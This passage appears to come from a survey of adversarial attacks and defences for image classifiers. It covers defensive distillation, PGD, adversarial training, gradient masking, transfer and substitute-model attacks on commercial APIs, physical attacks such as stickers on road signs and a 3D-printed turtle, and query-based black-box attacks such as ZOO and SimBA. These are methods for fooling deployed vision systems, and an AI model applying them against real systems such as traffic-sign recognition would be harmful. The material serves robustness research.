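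The Carlini–Wagner attack works on the logits, so this rounding does not affect it. It reached every target on the distilled networks, in all three norms. For random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say the defence adds almost no value. That understates the near doubling on CIFAR-10, although 0.60 is still only about three brightness levels per pixel value. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 steadily reduced JSMA's success, but on MNIST the temperature was uncorrelated with the length of the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack needed.

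Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, also got an older attack to work against defensive distillation. They scaled down the logits before the softmax and made two other small changes. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images and changed 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. Scaling the logits did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why.

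Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They changed the penalty so that it keeps falling until the target class leads by a margin κ. When they attacked an ordinary network with κ = 40, the images also fooled the distilled network.

Papernot and McDaniel later revised defensive distillation to avoid gradient masking. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), they still saw its main appeal as not having to generate adversarial examples for training. Adversarial training, the defence that lasted, depends on generating these examples.

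### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack for a fixed budget. Each step is

x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇ₓL)).

This is an FGSM step of size α, followed by a projection Π, which replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The search starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from other starting points and keep the best result.

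Here is one step with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, partway through an attack:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Current value | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Gradient | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.1 |
| After the step | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Permitted range | 0.10–0.30 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.87–1.00 |
| After clipping | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The perturbation budget limits how far the first pixel moves, and the valid brightness range limits the third. The second pixel moves the full 0.04, even though its gradient is the smallest, because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

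To see whether PGD gets stuck on low local peaks of the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It reached many peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Extra starts also made some difference in their tests. An MNIST network kept 91.8 per cent accuracy against 100 steps of PGD from one starting point, and 89.3 per cent against the best of 20 starts.

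### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues treat attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the choice of weights θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible. Adversarial training alternates between the two by running PGD on a batch of training images, then updating the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions, since the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst point. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in practice.

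If the largest possible loss within the perturbation budget is small enough for an image, no attack within that budget can change the image's predicted label. PGD may not find that largest loss, so a small loss under PGD does not prove that the image is safe.

A linear classifier shows how adversarial training changes what a model relies on. Suppose a pixel typically differs from its neutral value by 0.05 in the direction of the correct class. With a positive weight w, it adds 0.05w to the correct class's lead. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.1 can subtract 0.1w, so in the worst case the pixel reduces the lead by 0.05w. Ordinary training still gives the pixel a positive weight, but adversarial training pushes that weight towards zero, even if this reduces accuracy on clean images.

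The table below gives the original 2017 results as accuracy in per cent. For the transfer row, the attacker generated the adversarial images using a separately trained copy of the network.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| PGD, transferred from a copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD | 89.3 | 45.8 |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network's accuracy was 6.4 per cent under FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and invited others to attack both networks.

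Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to recognise that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained on PGD images sometimes gave every image the same label, even though networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

PGD overstated the ℓ2 robustness of their MNIST network, which was trained only against ℓ∞ changes. They reported quite good accuracy against perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 4.5, but the FAB attack later fooled such a network with much smaller ones.

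### A zero gradient next to the boundary

Gradient masking can hide a decision boundary even in one dimension. Suppose a model takes a single brightness value, rounds it down to a multiple of 0.1, subtracts 0.45, and outputs "light" if the result is positive and "dark" otherwise. At 0.49 the score is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the output is "dark". The score is constant from 0.4 up to 0.5, so the gradient at 0.49 is zero and PGD does not move, even though the output changes at 0.50, only 0.01 away. A random guess within 0.05 of the starting value would find the other output 40 per cent of the time.

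Some defences contain such staircases; *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives the example of storing pixels with fewer brightness levels. Staircases can also distort robustness estimates made without an attack. CLEVER estimates the distance to the boundary from the score's slope at random nearby points, so if the score is flat at all of them, the boundary seems far away. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) concludes that CLEVER therefore does not give a true lower bound on the perturbation needed.

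Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design necessarily masks gradients. They distinguish three forms and give a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as on the staircase. The attacker runs the real model forwards but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the example, ignoring the rounding gives a slope of 1, and a step of 0.02 leads to 0.51, which the real model calls "light".
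- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. If the slope is 3 half the time and −1 otherwise, a single sample often points the wrong way. The attacker averages over many samples, which here gives about 1.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the image through a long loop before classifying it. The attacker searches over a different variable that generates images the loop would leave unchanged, so there is no need to compute gradients through it.

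They also list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

All five signs mean that an attack failed where it should have succeeded. With an unlimited budget, for example, the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. The second sign is one reason to test defences with attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack.

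A defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot establish whether a defence based on random noise is masking its gradients.

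### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. They used the threat model in each paper. The last column gives the accuracy left after their attacks. These figures can't be used to rank the defences because the datasets and budgets differ.

| Defence | Method | Masking | Dataset | Accuracy left |
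|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to other images | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
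| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds images that fool an earlier network | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

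Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. By the paper's count, six of those were broken completely and Defense-GAN was broken partially. The count includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which its developers had proposed as a way to detect attacks rather than as a defence.

Thermometer encoding is a true step function. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80 per cent under white-box attack. The original paper also reported that adversarial images transferred from another network reduced accuracy further, to 67 per cent, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30 per cent, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding, because the encoded network had learned to resist only a weak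 attack.

The developers of the random resizing defence had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over such choices reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

Defense-GAN partly withstood attack because its search for the nearest generated image is imperfect. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that its generator could produce exactly, so a perfect search would have returned them unchanged and the classifier would have mislabelled them. In practice, the search error often moved the digit away from the adversarial point.

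Gradient masking still misleads researchers, and it can be unintentional. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained to read voting ballots made such confident predictions that their gradients rounded to zero, much as in defensive distillation. Modifying the loss function fixed the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images to remove perturbations. An attack that replaced the defence's gradient with random noise did about as well as one that used the real gradient, so the gradient contained hardly any information useful to the attacker.

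### What adversarial training costs

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for adversarial training. Their attacks left Mądry's CIFAR-10 network with 47 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the 45.8 per cent originally reported. The original results also lack the first two warning signs, since PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and white-box attacks reduced it more than transferred ones. This is good evidence that the network's robustness was not simply an effect of masking, although a stronger attack could still bring its accuracy below 45.8 per cent.

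Adversarial training lowered the same CIFAR-10 design's accuracy on clean images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. It also required seven PGD steps before each weight update, which makes training take roughly eight times as much computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the relative increase is even larger if robustness requires a larger network. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet.

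TRADES, a later variant, lets the defender choose how much clean accuracy to give up. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, the method minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a second term:

L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The KL divergence measures how much the perturbation changes the predicted probabilities. A larger β puts more weight on keeping them stable, and β is usually set to 6 for CIFAR-10. TRADES can also mask gradients, which leads to overestimated robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, cites work that found this in networks trained with certain settings.

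*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust networks with ordinary ones and finds that the robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 classify between 50 and 84 per cent of clean images correctly, while the ordinary reference network reaches 93.58 per cent. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but a substantial gap remains between networks with the same or similar architectures. The gap is smallest on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where one robust network reaches 95.51 per cent on clean images.

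## Adversarial examples that work on unseen models and printed objects

Carlini–Wagner and PGD both need the target network's gradients. An attacker who can't inspect the target can run them on another network and submit the resulting image, hoping that it fools the target too. In the strictest version of this transfer attack, which *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls "one-shot", the attacker gets no feedback from the target for improving the image.

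Attacks on physical objects involve a similar uncertainty. The attacker may know the network but not the camera's angle, its distance from the object or the lighting. In both cases, it helps to optimise the average result over many networks or views.

### Training a substitute from the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, considered an attacker who has neither the target network nor its training data and sees only the labels the network gives to submitted images. The attacker uses these labels to train a substitute network with similar decision boundaries, then attacks the substitute.

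The attacker first has to decide which images to submit. There are far too many possible images to try them all, and substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful, probably because noise does not resemble the target's usual inputs. Papernot and colleagues therefore started with a few realistic images and used the substitute itself to generate more:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
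2. Ask the target to label them, and train the substitute on the results.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's score for the class the target chose. Move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and add the new image to the set.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set.

Step 3 is called Jacobian-based data augmentation because the gradient is one row of the Jacobian that JSMA uses. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's boundaries.

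Each round doubles the number of images, so an initial set of 100 grows to 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that adds only 400 images per round after the third, which reduces the total for ten rounds to 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600.

Papernot et al. first attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on a customer's data without revealing its design. They uploaded MNIST digits and received a classifier with 94.97 per cent accuracy. They then trained a substitute network to imitate it, starting from 150 MNIST test digits. The substitute reached only 81.20 per cent accuracy, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24 per cent of the FGSM images generated from the substitute with ε = 0.3. The substitute evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier for the attack to work, since one that started from 100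 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad had an accuracy of 67.00 per cent, and MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 78.72 per cent of the images generated from it.

They repeated the test on services from Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression (a softmax classifier with no hidden layers) as the substitute. The table gives the percentage of FGSM images that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3. The middle row uses the version that saves queries and periodically reverses the direction of the augmentation steps.

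| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

Papernot and colleagues created all three target classifiers themselves by uploading MNIST digits, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the targets as real-world image recognition systems. Amazon's was only a logistic regression model. The Amazon and Google classifiers misclassified about 8 per cent of clean digits, and a change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see. Still, the experiments show that an attacker with a few hundred or thousand labels can copy a hidden classifier's boundaries well enough to fool it, at least on a simple task.

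Papernot and colleagues also tested a harder task, recognising 43 kinds of German traffic sign. A network they trained locally misclassified between 64.24 and 69.03 per cent of the transferred images at the same ε. They concluded that the substitute's design has a limited effect on transfer. However, in one MNIST test at ε = 0.4, the misclassification rate ranged from 43.48 to 75.74 per cent across nine substitute designs, and was highest when the substitute had the same design as the target.

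A substitute can also get around gradient masking, because it has useful gradients even when the target does not. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM images with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.12 per cent of images when it used the network's own gradients and on 38.54 per cent when it used a substitute's. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later listed a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3 instead, both rates were below 1.4 per cent.

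### Why a chosen label seldom transfers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer between ImageNet classifiers. They used 100 photographs that five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly. They built adversarial examples on one network, or on four together, and tested them on a network they had not used or queried.

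| Goal | Success with one source network | Success with four |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| A chosen wrong label | 0–4% | 11–46% |

The perturbations that transferred to unseen models were much larger than those in white-box attacks. With one source network, the root-mean-square change was about 23 of 255 brightness levels. Changes of less than 2 levels fooled the source network but did not transfer well.

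To see why targeted attacks fail, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that the five networks gave to one photograph as it was altered along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one. All five networks gave the correct label only in a small region around the original, and the boundaries of these regions lined up well. A change large enough to fool one network therefore usually fools the others too. Farther out, the networks gave different labels, so a change that makes one network answer "orange" may produce a different label on another. Across the plotted plane, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so most targets can't be reached along these directions.

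The networks' gradients, by contrast, were almost perpendicular to one another. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that perturbations transfer because different models learn similar weights. Papernot and colleagues did find correlated gradients, but between a target model and a substitute trained to copy it.

With several source networks, Liu and colleagues minimised

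−log(Σ αᵢ·pᵢ(x′)) + λ·d(x, x′),

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the target class, αᵢ is its weight in the average, and d is the size of the perturbation. A perturbation that works only because of one network's peculiarities raises just one term of the sum. The targeted attack worked better on the ResNets (38 to 46 per cent) than on VGG-16 (24) or GoogLeNet (11), probably because two other ResNets were among the sources whenever the target was a ResNet. The targeted perturbations were also larger, at about 30 levels, but larger perturbations had not helped when there was only one source.

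Liu and colleagues then submitted their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own set of labels and an unknown network and training data. Of the targeted images built on four networks, 76 per cent received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18 per cent received labels close to the target. For images built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57 and 2 per cent. Clarifai labelled a picture of rose hips aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Liu and colleagues judged the matches by eye, so the percentages are approximate. This test is closer to a real attack than the MNIST experiments because Clarifai had built the classifier itself.

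### Making perturbations less specific to their source

Attacks that are stronger on their source network can transfer worse to other networks. In a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, FGSM fooled its source network on 49.2 per cent of images and its iterative version on 99.6 per cent, but FGSM did better on most of the other networks. The extra steps overfit the perturbation to the source network, and most methods for improving transfer are designed to prevent this.

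Momentum smooths the direction of the search. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients,

g ← μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

and steps in the direction of the sign of g. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients in three successive steps are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Iterative gradient sign moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the momentum version moves it up every time.

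Input transformations change the image before each gradient calculation. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM), for example, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size, so perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions fail during the search. Other attacks shift, rotate or mask the image, or mix in part of another one.

Some attacks target intermediate features instead of the final scores. They try to make a hidden layer respond very differently to the altered image than to the original, since networks with different designs often have similar features in these layers. More recent versions estimate which features matter for the correct class and target those.

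Liu and colleagues' attack uses an ensemble, which averages over several networks. An attacker with few networks can create variants of one, for example by switching off random units. Wang and colleagues found that such variants tend to do worse than truly different networks, because the variants are too similar to one another.

Wang and colleagues collected more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The source was usually a single ResNet-50, or four convolutional networks for ensemble attacks. Their published averages include the source networks, which favours attacks with several sources. The table below instead averages their results over nine models outside the ensemble: four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and five defences.

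| Attack | Main idea | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | Ten small steps | 19.1% |
| FGSM | One step | 23.2% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 27.7% |
| DIM | Momentum with random resizing and padding | 39.2% |
| Plain ensemble | Momentum with four source networks | 52.2% |
| BFA | Intermediate features | 61.7% |
| MBA | Many sampled variants of the source networks | 63.0% |
| LTP | A second network trained to produce perturbations | 64.4% |
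| MEF | A search for regions where the loss stays high | 69.7% |
| DRA | Further training of the source network | 82.2% |
| OPS | Many random transformations and perturbations | 87.7% |

Adding three source networks to the momentum attack nearly doubled its average. The best single-source attacks did even better, but the table isn't enough to determine which idea is best, because the attacks differ greatly in how many gradients they compute and an attacker can combine several ideas. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks within the same family and reporting the amount of computation.

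Some of the success rates also include ordinary errors. FGSM, iterative gradient sign and MI-FGSM all had success rates between 39.7 and 40.6 per cent on the adversarially trained network. Most of these successes are probably images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

The benchmark results also give reason to doubt earlier claims of progress. VMI-FGSM, an older attack that combines momentum with gradients from points near the current image, averaged 43.4 per cent on the same nine models. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM came later but averaged only 26.3 and 28.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues blame comparisons that leave out strong baselines or test a new input transformation only against attacks that use none. They also criticise tests on images with fractional pixel values, since a real attacker has to save the image in an ordinary file format, which rounds the perturbation.

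Targeted transfer has improved a great deal since 2016. L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. With a single ResNet-50 as the source and no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels, it produced the chosen label on 41.5 to 93.6 per cent of images across seven other undefended networks. The paper names Everywhere Attack as the best method, but L2T has higher scores on all seven. On the adversarially trained network, L2T reached the target on only 0.2 per cent of images. OPS was the exception among targeted attacks, with 45.2 per cent.

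### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They attacked an Inception v3 network with full access to its weights and printed the images on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. Software then used printed markers to crop each picture and correct its perspective.

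The table shows the network's percentage accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels. Each row uses a different random sample of 102 images.

| Attack | Adversarial images, digital | Adversarial images, photographed | Clean images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

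In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attack on digital images became the weakest once the images were photographed. They measured this loss with the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly again once photographed. The rate was 12.5 per cent for FGSM, 40.4 per cent for iterative gradient sign and 72.2 per cent for the attack towards the least likely class. As with transfer between networks, the iterative attacks' extra steps had produced finer perturbations that depended on exact pixel values.

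Choosing the images that had fooled the network most confidently in digital form did not help the iterative attacks. The destruction rate rose to 60.0 per cent for iterative gradient sign but fell to 5.1 per cent for FGSM. In separate tests on digital images, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on adversarial examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80 to 90 per cent of those from iterative attacks.

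These conditions favoured the attacker, because a camera on a car or robot photographs objects from different distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupts most attacks. A perturbation that works at one distance produces a different pattern of pixels at another, so a car might misclassify a sign in a few frames and classify it correctly in the rest.

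### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replied that standard attacks fail at other angles because they optimise for only one view. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises the average over random transformations t of

log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)).

Each t turns the image or object into one possible view, for example by rotating it, darkening it or adding camera noise. The second term keeps the colours of the altered and original versions similar in that view. At each step the attack draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Researchers later used the same averaging to break the random resizing defence.

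EOT takes the logarithm of the target's probability for each view before averaging, so a pattern that fails from some angles is penalised heavily. Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and another gives 0.6 from both. The average logarithms are −2.31 and −0.51, so the second pattern scores much higher. Liu and colleagues' ensemble averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. If the two views were two networks, the scores would be −0.69 and −0.51, a much smaller difference. This may explain why their targeted images sometimes missed the target even on networks used to build them.

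For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t is a 3D rendering. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 flat images, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and random changes in size, position, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the randomly chosen target label in 96.4 per cent of the transformed views. For 200 simulated 3D objects seen from any angle, the average was 83.4 per cent, although the rate was much lower for some objects.

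They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, with target classes "rifle" and "espresso" respectively, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. Because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately, they had included random colour errors among the transformations.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

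The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

This is good evidence against the claim that a change of angle defeats physical attacks, but weaker evidence against the objection about distance. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0, a factor of 1.2, whereas a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range. Covering a wider range of views also generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of the altered objects in the study were visibly changed. The attackers had full access to the network and chose the viewpoints by walking around the two objects.

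### Glasses, signs and patches

Other physical attacks average over real photographs instead of simulated views. Athalye and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition by Sharif and co-authors, in which the attacker wears printed glasses frames. The method optimises the pattern on the frames over head-on portraits. It can change the frames a lot but leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it resembles a sparse attack more than FGSM.

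Evtimov, Eykholt and co-authors developed a similar method for flat objects such as road signs, where the perturbation can be applied with stickers. They optimised over a fixed set of photographs of the object, so they did not have to simulate lighting and camera effects. But the attacker must take and prepare many photographs of each object, and Athalye and colleagues see no clear way to extend the method to three-dimensional objects.

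Brown and co-authors used EOT to create the adversarial patch, a small printed image that an attacker can place in any scene to make a classifier give a chosen label. Because a patch has to work with many different backgrounds, its optimization averages over scenes as well as views. A universal perturbation also has to work on many images, but it changes the whole picture slightly instead of completely covering a small area. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary tests that ordinary universal perturbations do not necessarily keep working when the view changes.

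A physical attack on an unknown model has to work after the image is photographed and on a different network from the one it was designed to fool. Kurakin and colleagues gave a small demonstration with a phone app that used a different network from the one they had attacked. The app recognised a clean printed picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered versions. The researchers did not measure how often the attack worked on the app.

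## SimBA: random steps guided by confidence scores

A transfer attack can fail because the attacker's network differs from the target. If the target returns scores along with its labels, the attacker can attack it directly, without a second network. SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class. Earlier score-based attacks used the scores to estimate the gradient, which takes many queries on a large image.

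### Estimating the gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the slope for one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises the value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

slope ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ changes only the i-th value, by 1, and f is a loss computed from the scores. With h = 0.0001, if the two losses are 2.00003 and 1.99997, the slope is 0.00006/0.0002 = 0.3. Each value takes two queries, so one gradient for Inception v3's 268,203 input values takes 536,406 queries. An iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

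ZOO minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective, but uses log probabilities because the attacker can't see the logits. The gap between two log probabilities equals the gap between the two logits, so the value of the objective doesn't change. To save queries, ZOO updates 128 values at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient first. On ImageNet, it also searches for a 32×32-pixel perturbation and enlarges it to cover the image.

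ZOO's untargeted attacks always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbations 1 and 11 per cent larger, respectively, than those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. ZOO also fooled Inception v3 on 88.9 per cent of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries per image. Chen and colleagues' one targeted ImageNet attack made the network label a bagel "grand piano" and took about 3.9 million queries.

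In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) replaced single-pixel changes with random changes to every pixel at once. Their query-limited (QL) attack queries the classifier once with a random noise pattern added to the image and once with it subtracted, then multiplies the pattern by the difference in the target class's probability. Averaging the results over 25 patterns, or 50 queries, gives a rough gradient for one PGD step. On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries.

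The gradient estimate is very rough. With k random patterns and d pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/d). For 25 patterns and 268,203 values, that is about 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. An image with twice as many values requires twice as many queries for the same accuracy.

An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random fifth of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. One step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60 per cent of images. They also proved that the QL attack's estimate is close to the best possible for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

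Their own attack, Bandits-TD, therefore relies on two things an attacker does know. Gradients at successive steps are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, so the attack carries its estimate over from one step to the next and corrects it. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so one number can stand for a whole square of them. Using squares of 5×5 pixels, for example, would reduce the number of values to estimate by a factor of 25.

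On Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the QL attack failed on 22.2 per cent of images in ℓ∞ and Bandits-TD failed on 4.6 per cent. In ℓ2, the failure rates were 34.4 and 15.5 per cent. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) reran both attacks in ℓ∞ on the same type of network and found a smaller gap, with failure rates of 13.2 and 8.4 per cent.

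Average query counts can hide such improvements because they usually include only successful attacks. A version of Bandits-TD that used only the similarity between steps averaged 1,781 queries in ℓ∞, slightly more than the QL attack's 1,735, although it failed about half as often. Its average includes difficult images on which the QL attack failed. On the images where the QL attack succeeded, the Bandits version averaged 1,214.

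### Add, subtract or discard

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, did without a gradient estimate altogether. They reasoned that if the decision boundary is close, the attacker does not have to be careful about the exact direction in which to approach it. SimBA needs a step size ε, which here is the length of one step and not the budget for the whole perturbation. It also needs an orthonormal basis, which is a set of directions that each have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. The untargeted attack is a short loop:

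1. Pick a random direction from the basis that the attack has not used before.
2. Add ε times this direction to the image and query the model. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. If it does not fall, subtract the same amount from the image instead and query again. If the probability falls now, keep this change.
4. If neither change helps, discard the direction.
5. Stop if the label has changed or the limit on steps is reached. Otherwise start again.

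A targeted attack keeps the changes that raise the probability of the target class. Here are the first two steps of an untargeted attack on a picture of a cat, with ε = 0.2 and directions that each change one colour value of one pixel:

| Direction | Change | Probability of "cat" | Queries so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.800 | 1 | Starting point |
| First | +0.2 | 0.805 | 2 | Rejected |
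| First | −0.2 | 0.790 | 3 | Kept |
| Second | +0.2 | 0.770 | 4 | Kept |

Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, since the first sign works about half the time.

The perpendicular directions keep the length of the perturbation predictable. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, so after T kept steps

‖δ‖₂² = ε² + ε² + … + ε² = T·ε², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ = √T·ε.

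Discarded directions add nothing to the perturbation, so √T·ε is an upper bound on its length if T counts every direction tried. With a step size of 0.2, 400 kept steps give a length of 20 × 0.2 = 4. If the attack could reuse directions, 400 steps in the same direction would give a length of 80, and steps in opposite directions would cancel out, wasting queries. Smaller steps require more queries, since reaching a length of 4 at ε = 0.1 takes 1,600 kept steps.

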